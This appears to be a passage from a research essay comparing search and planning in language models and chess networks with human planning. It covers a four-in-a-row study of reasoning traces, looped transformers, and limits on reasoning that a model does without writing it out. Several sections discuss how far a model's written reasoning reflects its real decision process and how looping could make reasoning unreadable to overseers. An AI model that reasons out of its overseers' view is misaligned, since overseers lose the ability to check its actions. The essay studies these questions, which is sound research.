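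Training can shorten written reasoning as well as replace it. The smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained wrote around 1,000 characters per problem, compared with over 10,000 for Qwen3, and did better than Qwen3 on the three tasks with the most explicit steps. But on two of those tasks, direct answers without written reasoning stayed close to chance. According to the proofs in *Ceiling of a Task*, training can't remove the need to write out steps when a problem needs more dependent steps than the network can fit into one pass.

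### Search trees from a four-in-a-row tournament

Written steps may also have little connection to the answer that follows them. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a fluent explanation of a chess move can be unrelated to the process that selected it. For example, C1-4B's training rewarded correct final moves and never checked the reasoning.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to model human planning. The game is much less common online than chess, so a model has less memorized play to draw on. The researchers held a tournament of 27 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, in which every pair played four games. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete records. These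 produced 9,696 reasoning traces, one per turn.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. A move the model considered became a branch at depth one, the opponent's reply went to depth two, and so on. The researchers compared 140 of the trees with trees made by hand. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of cases and the entire tree in 75%, and most of the mismatches were small.

Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across models. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, and depth did not improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for that number. Because there were only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, the data can't rule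 out a modest benefit from depth.

### Which parts of the tree affect the move

Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of the trees predicted the moves. They scored positions with a heuristic based on the one from the human study, and compared several ways of combining the scores. One version gives each branch the value

V = (1 − γ) × score of the position + γ × value after the best next move.

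If γ is 1, only the positions at the ends of the lines count, as in minimax. If γ is 0, the rule is "myopic" and counts only the board right after the player's own move.

In the earlier chess example, taking the rook with the queen scores 5 at once and a net −4 after the best reply, so V = 5 − 9γ. Taking the pawn with the knight scores 1 at once and a net 0 after the reply, so V = 1 − γ. A player with γ below 0.5 takes the rook and loses the queen, even if they have seen the reply.

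The myopic rule predicted moves better than minimax for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the actual move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The best-fitting γ was near zero for every model. With a more general set of board features, it was zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so some models may have given deeper positions a little weight.

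The comparison may be unfair to minimax because the trees are incomplete. If a trace includes the opponent's reply to one candidate move but not to another, minimax scores the first move after the reply and the second before any reply. Since a good reply lowers the score, this can penalize the moves the model examined most closely.

In a second test, which doesn't depend on scoring the trees, the researchers cut passages from the reasoning of three models, then had each model choose again immediately based on what remained.

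| Passages removed | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the most-examined rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but keeping passages that mention only the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but also keeping passages that mention only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

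Removing the analysis of the chosen move often changed the model's choice, which is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the move. Removing the analysis of a rejected move almost never changed the choice, and the deeper passages seem to have had little effect.

The deeper analysis may still have influenced the model's choice, though. A passage that mentions only the model's own move can include a verdict such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have reached through the deeper analysis. Similarly, if someone erased a chess player's calculations but left the note "wins", the player would choose the same move, even though the calculations had produced the note. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the deeper text to make its final choice once the verdict is written, but it can't rule out that the deeper text helped form the verdict.

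Chen and colleagues suggest that models might ignore their own look-ahead because they are bad at carrying values back through a long text, or because they have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. They add that ignoring distant positions could be sensible if the model often gets them wrong. In Gobet's SEARCH model, people stop calculating early for a similar reason.

### Written depth and human depth

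Chen and colleagues contrast these results with human expertise, which they say depends on deeper search. They compare the models' 1.78 plies with the four to six plies estimated for people in the same game. They acknowledge that the two figures come from different methods. They measured the models' depth from written reasoning, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human depth from the moves people chose, and got a higher figure than the players themselves reported. The difference in methods could therefore explain some of the gap.

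A language model can also calculate further ahead than its written reasoning shows. The text might include only a candidate move even though the forward pass also accounts for the opponent's reply, just as people's spoken reports can leave out silent steps.

The finding about choices is a better basis for comparison, since both studies tested which rule best predicts the moves. A tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did, while the myopic rule was the better predictor for language models. Even this comparison is inexact, because the model of human play could build whatever tree best fitted the moves, while the rules for language models had to use the trees in the text. Fitting the human search model to the language models' moves, without using the written reasoning, would make the results directly comparable.

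It also matters which people the models are compared with. The models had probably seen little of this game, and Collins and colleagues found that people playing a new game for the first time choose moves much as if they were following a one-step rule. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the models write like experts but choose like beginners. They suggest that people keep their thinking short when it doesn't help because thinking takes effort, whereas a language model's training may do nothing to discourage deliberation that has no effect on its move.

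## How the limits on people and on networks differ

Effort limits people and networks differently. They also differ in how many steps they can take before giving an answer, what information they can keep along the way, and how they acquired their quick judgements.

### How many steps fit into a second

The comparison between a forward pass and a grandmaster with one second to move depends partly on how far ahead a person could look in that second. The table uses the rates that brain recordings suggest and the rate that Gobet assumed in his SEARCH model.

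| Kind of step | Time per step | Steps in one second | Steps in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast brain sequences, quickest | 40 ms | 25 | 15,000 |
| Fast brain sequences, slowest | 200 ms | 5 | 3,000 |
| Slow brain sequences | 800 ms | 1.25 | 750 |
| Imagined chess moves in SEARCH | 2 seconds | 0.5 | 300 |

The slow rate comes from an experiment called *Consolidation of Sequential Planning*. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. People learned a loop of nine objects and then received offers. An offer might start at the taxi and give two points for each animal and minus one for anything else, until they reached something red. To work out an offer's value, they had to go through the loop in their heads. The researchers compared brain activity on trials that began at one object with activity on trials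 that began one object earlier. The same pattern appeared after a constant delay, as expected if people were going through the same objects one step behind.

The fast rate is harder to interpret. *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans* estimates that a sequence of four states lasts about 120 milliseconds. But the sequences ran backwards, and they contained the path the person then chose no more often than chance would predict, so they may have more to do with memory than planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite other studies that link such sequences to planning. The slow rate still seems the safer estimate of how fast people deliberately look ahead. At that rate, a grandmaster has time to imagine one move and barely start on the reply.

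Leela's network has 15 layers, and there is fairly firm evidence that it represents future moves up to the fifth ply. If it worked out these plies in order, it would have three layers for each, though nobody has shown that it works in order. Even so, a single pass may well represent moves further ahead than a person can consciously imagine in a second.

At three layers per step, the 750 steps in ten minutes would take 2,250 layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) gives far fewer for two language models, 28 for Qwen-7B and 64 for Qwen-32B.

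Layers are a crude unit, because each one contains many smaller operations that have to happen in order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations that combine at most two numbers, so adding up four numbers takes two steps. By their count, the longest chain in one pass of Gemma 3 27B has at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

steps, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. These steps are far smaller than imagining a chess move, so the figure can't be set against the 750.

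There are also theoretical reasons to expect networks to have trouble with planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve planning problems in general. Such results concern problems that grow without limit, and they can have little bearing on problems of ordinary size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* quotes a theorem that a transformer with L layers must fail at a certain L-step task once the input is long enough. For Qwen-7B, the input would have to be so long that its token count has more than 10³⁴ digits, while the paper's tests used 100 to 1,000 tokens.

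Human solving times are a poor guide to the number of steps a network takes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks without written reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. At the slow rate, a person takes 225 steps in three minutes, which is probably more than the number of layers in the model. The model must have done some of the work in parallel, or have stored results that people have to work out.

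Because a network has a fixed number of layers, it is much less likely to carry out a long line of search in one pass than a person is in ten minutes of thought. But this limit gives no reason to expect the network to look ahead less in one pass than a person does in one second.

### Using the same circuit again

A chess player who can recognize an exposed king can use that knowledge at every move of an imagined line, because the brain can send the result of one step back through the same circuits. In a feed-forward network, information passes through each layer once. If layer 4 contains a detector for exposed kings, the network can't use it on a position first represented in layer 9. Training has to produce a separate copy of the detector in a later layer.

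Needing separate patterns for each ply weakens the comparison with chess experts more than the number of layers does. In Chase and Simon's account, the player recognizes familiar patterns in each imagined position. A master with 50,000 patterns would have to store 250,000 if each of five plies needed its own set. Leela's network only partly avoids this duplication, by using the same attention head for different plies in different puzzles.

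Language models may have the same difficulty with facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts, such as that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python. The models could often say who created Kevin's favorite language without writing any reasoning. When the second fact was invented too, they failed unless the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. One possible explanation is that the second fact has to be stored in a later layer than the first, and that well-known facts are more likely to be available in several layers, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

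A recurrent network can avoid the copying. In a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token. According to *LoopCD* (2026), a model with p layers before the loop, k inside it and l after it stores p + k + l layers but runs p + kd + l if the loop runs d times. The research model Huginn has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it, and the loop runs 32 times, so the model stores 8 layers but runs 132.

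A loop could also run longer on hard problems, whereas extra layers use the same amount of computation on every input, as the Poggio Lab at MIT points out. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the number of loops as an exchange rate between written and internal computation, because the model has to write less when the block runs more often for each token.

This became a practical matter in 2026, when news reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the reported design resembles Huginn's. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune (2026) wrote that several AI safety experts worried less about Astra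 than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Rohan Subramani tested Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that chain several facts together, without allowing any written reasoning. One question describes a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani made the question harder by describing the capital less and less directly.

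| How the question identifies the capital | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani suggests that looping helps because the model can look up stored facts several times, even if its total depth has hardly grown. That fits the argument about copies, but comparing Astra with Sol doesn't isolate looping, since the two surely differ in other ways. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but Subramani replies that this doesn't explain how the model manages the extra steps.

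*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can probably handle tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, with much better results on serial tasks. Yet Subramani thinks that people who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra misses. Looking up facts one after another evidently remains hard for a network that does well on problems that would take a person much longer.

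Recurrence makes search easier to learn, but a network may not use its spare steps to search. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, a method that trains models to reason in internal numbers instead of text. On longer chains, the models often skipped the early steps, computed some of the later ones, and combined these with the last piece of input. The recurrent Sokoban network is better evidence that training can produce a planner, because it had no examples of search to copy and nobody built a search procedure around it.

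Chen, Callaway and colleagues trained a recurrent network that could query a model of its environment before acting, at a small penalty. On the task with the loop of objects, it queried the next object in line 97% of the time. It learned this strategy from rewards, but the researchers had supplied the environment model.

Written reasoning also lets a network reuse the same layers, once for every token. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any logical circuit with T components if it writes T steps. In principle, this removes the limit on depth. But as the four-in-a-row tournament showed, a model may make little use of the search it writes.

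### Holding a position in mind

A person loses track of an imagined board in a way Leela's network does not. Chase and Simon's master recalled about eight chunks of a middle-game position. The network has 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total, and every layer can update all of them. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since one chunk may stand for a whole castled king and the network may use hundreds of numbers for an empty square.

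Chen, Callaway and colleagues describe a planning task that shows how limited memory affects search. People had to find the best route through a branching diagram and could see the points at each stop only while looking directly at it. They looked at the first stops on the routes more than once per trial, which a program with a perfect record of its search would not need to do. When the researchers limited their own network's memory, it also returned to good options more often. De Groot's players may have returned to the same moves partly because their memory was limited.

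A network can hold many candidates in memory at once, and a newer Leela network seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel. Networks should therefore be more likely to compare many options shallowly than people, who have to consider them more or less one at a time.

Between passes, though, people have the advantage. A player remembers the plan from the previous move, while Leela's network starts again. A language model can read what it has written, but the text carries much less information than the model's internal state can hold. In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the model chooses each token from 151,936 possibilities, which conveys at most about 17 bits. Internally it has 2,048 numbers for each token, or 32,768 bits if each number takes 16 bits.

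Later passes can also use the internal numbers from earlier tokens, but this information only moves towards deeper layers. In an ordinary transformer, a conclusion the model reaches in its last layer can return to the first layer only as text. This makes a long search without written notes less likely in a network than in a person. A loop, or a memory that stores internal numbers from one query to the next, would weaken that limit. If a network has such a memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can no longer bound its hidden serial reasoning from its size and the length of its text.

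### Millions of games

A person who played ten games of chess a day for twenty years would play 73,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, about 600 times as many. The network that learned from Stockfish's scores was trained on 15.3 billion of them. A person who studied one score a second without sleeping would need about 485 years to study them all.

So much practice should reduce a network's need for search. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that planning, unlike habit, can find good actions in situations a person has never met. People can't practise enough to have met most situations, so they have more reason to plan than a network does.

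In the model by Hubinger and colleagues, more training makes a stronger search worthwhile but makes search less important to the result. In the earlier example, with 1,000 kinds of situation and 10,000 bits of training, search made the total ten times larger. If training supplies 1,000,000 bits instead, and building a given amount of search still takes the same number of bits, the best amount of search is 500 bits, five times as much as before. Heuristics supply another 750 bits, so the total is 1,250 bits, only 25% more than the 1,000 bits without search.

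This calculation relies on the model's doubtful assumptions, so it is weak evidence about any real network. But it does show that whether a network has seen enough to rely on heuristics is a separate question from whether it contains search.

The number of games also overstates the network's advantage, because people learn more from each game. They analyze their losses and can learn a rule from a short explanation. They also do a lot of search while practicing, which is one reason they need much less practice.

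### Feedback on every move

Chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for both people and networks, but networks get far more detailed feedback. After a game of 80 plies, a player without a coach or a chess program learns who won. AlphaZero's network is trained on that result for each of the 80 positions, along with the search's probabilities for the possible moves. The network trained on Stockfish's scores got a value for every legal move.

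Detailed feedback can correct a bad habit wherever it occurs, which leaves fewer mistakes for a search to fix. But the feedback in these programs came from a search. When the right move depends on a reply two plies later, a network may have to take that reply into account to match the target. Leela's network may have learned to look ahead this way.

A precise target can also be a poor one, as when Stockfish's scores did not distinguish a quick mate from a slow one. Language models often learn from a grade on the final answer alone, which rewards a lucky shortcut as much as careful reasoning. That feedback is no better than a chess player's, and it could favor either search or heuristics, depending on which gets the right answer with less computation.

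### Whose search the heuristics came from

A grandmaster's quick judgement comes partly from their own past analysis, and when it fails, they can return to that slower method. A network that copies another system's output may never have had a slower method to return to. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, and Maia learned from moves that came from human players' thinking.

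AlphaZero's network helped guide the searches it learned from, but it received only their results. Taking away the tree search therefore removes the part of AlphaZero that did the analysis, whereas a grandmaster given less time can still analyze, but for fewer seconds.

Training a network to copy the results of a search makes it less likely to have a general way of searching that it can use in unfamiliar positions, such as those of Chess960. But this training may also teach the network to look ahead in familiar positions, so how a network was trained isn't enough to show whether it searches.

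Reasoning models first learn from human text, and developers then reward them when their own chains of thought lead to correct answers. This second stage is more like a person's practice, and any search it teaches probably happens in the written chain of thought at least as much as in a single pass through the network.

| Difference from a person | Effect on search in the network | Strength of the evidence |
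|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | Long lines much less likely in one pass; short ones still possible | Strong for very long lines; weak on how many layers a ply takes |
| Each layer runs once per pass | Less likely, because later steps need their own copies of stored knowledge | Moderate |
| Loops, in networks that have them | More likely than in a feed-forward network | Moderate: the Sokoban network plans, but Astra's gains may have other causes |
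| Written reasoning | Long search becomes possible | Strong that it lifts the limit on depth; weak that models choose by the search they write |
| More memory within a pass | Broad, shallow comparison more likely | Weak |
| Less memory between passes | Long search less likely without text or loops | Moderate |
| Far more practice | Search adds less to the result, but need not be absent | Weak: it rests mainly on a simple model |
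| More detailed feedback | Could go either way | Weak |
| Heuristics copied from another system | A general slow method less likely; look-ahead in familiar positions perhaps more likely | Weak |
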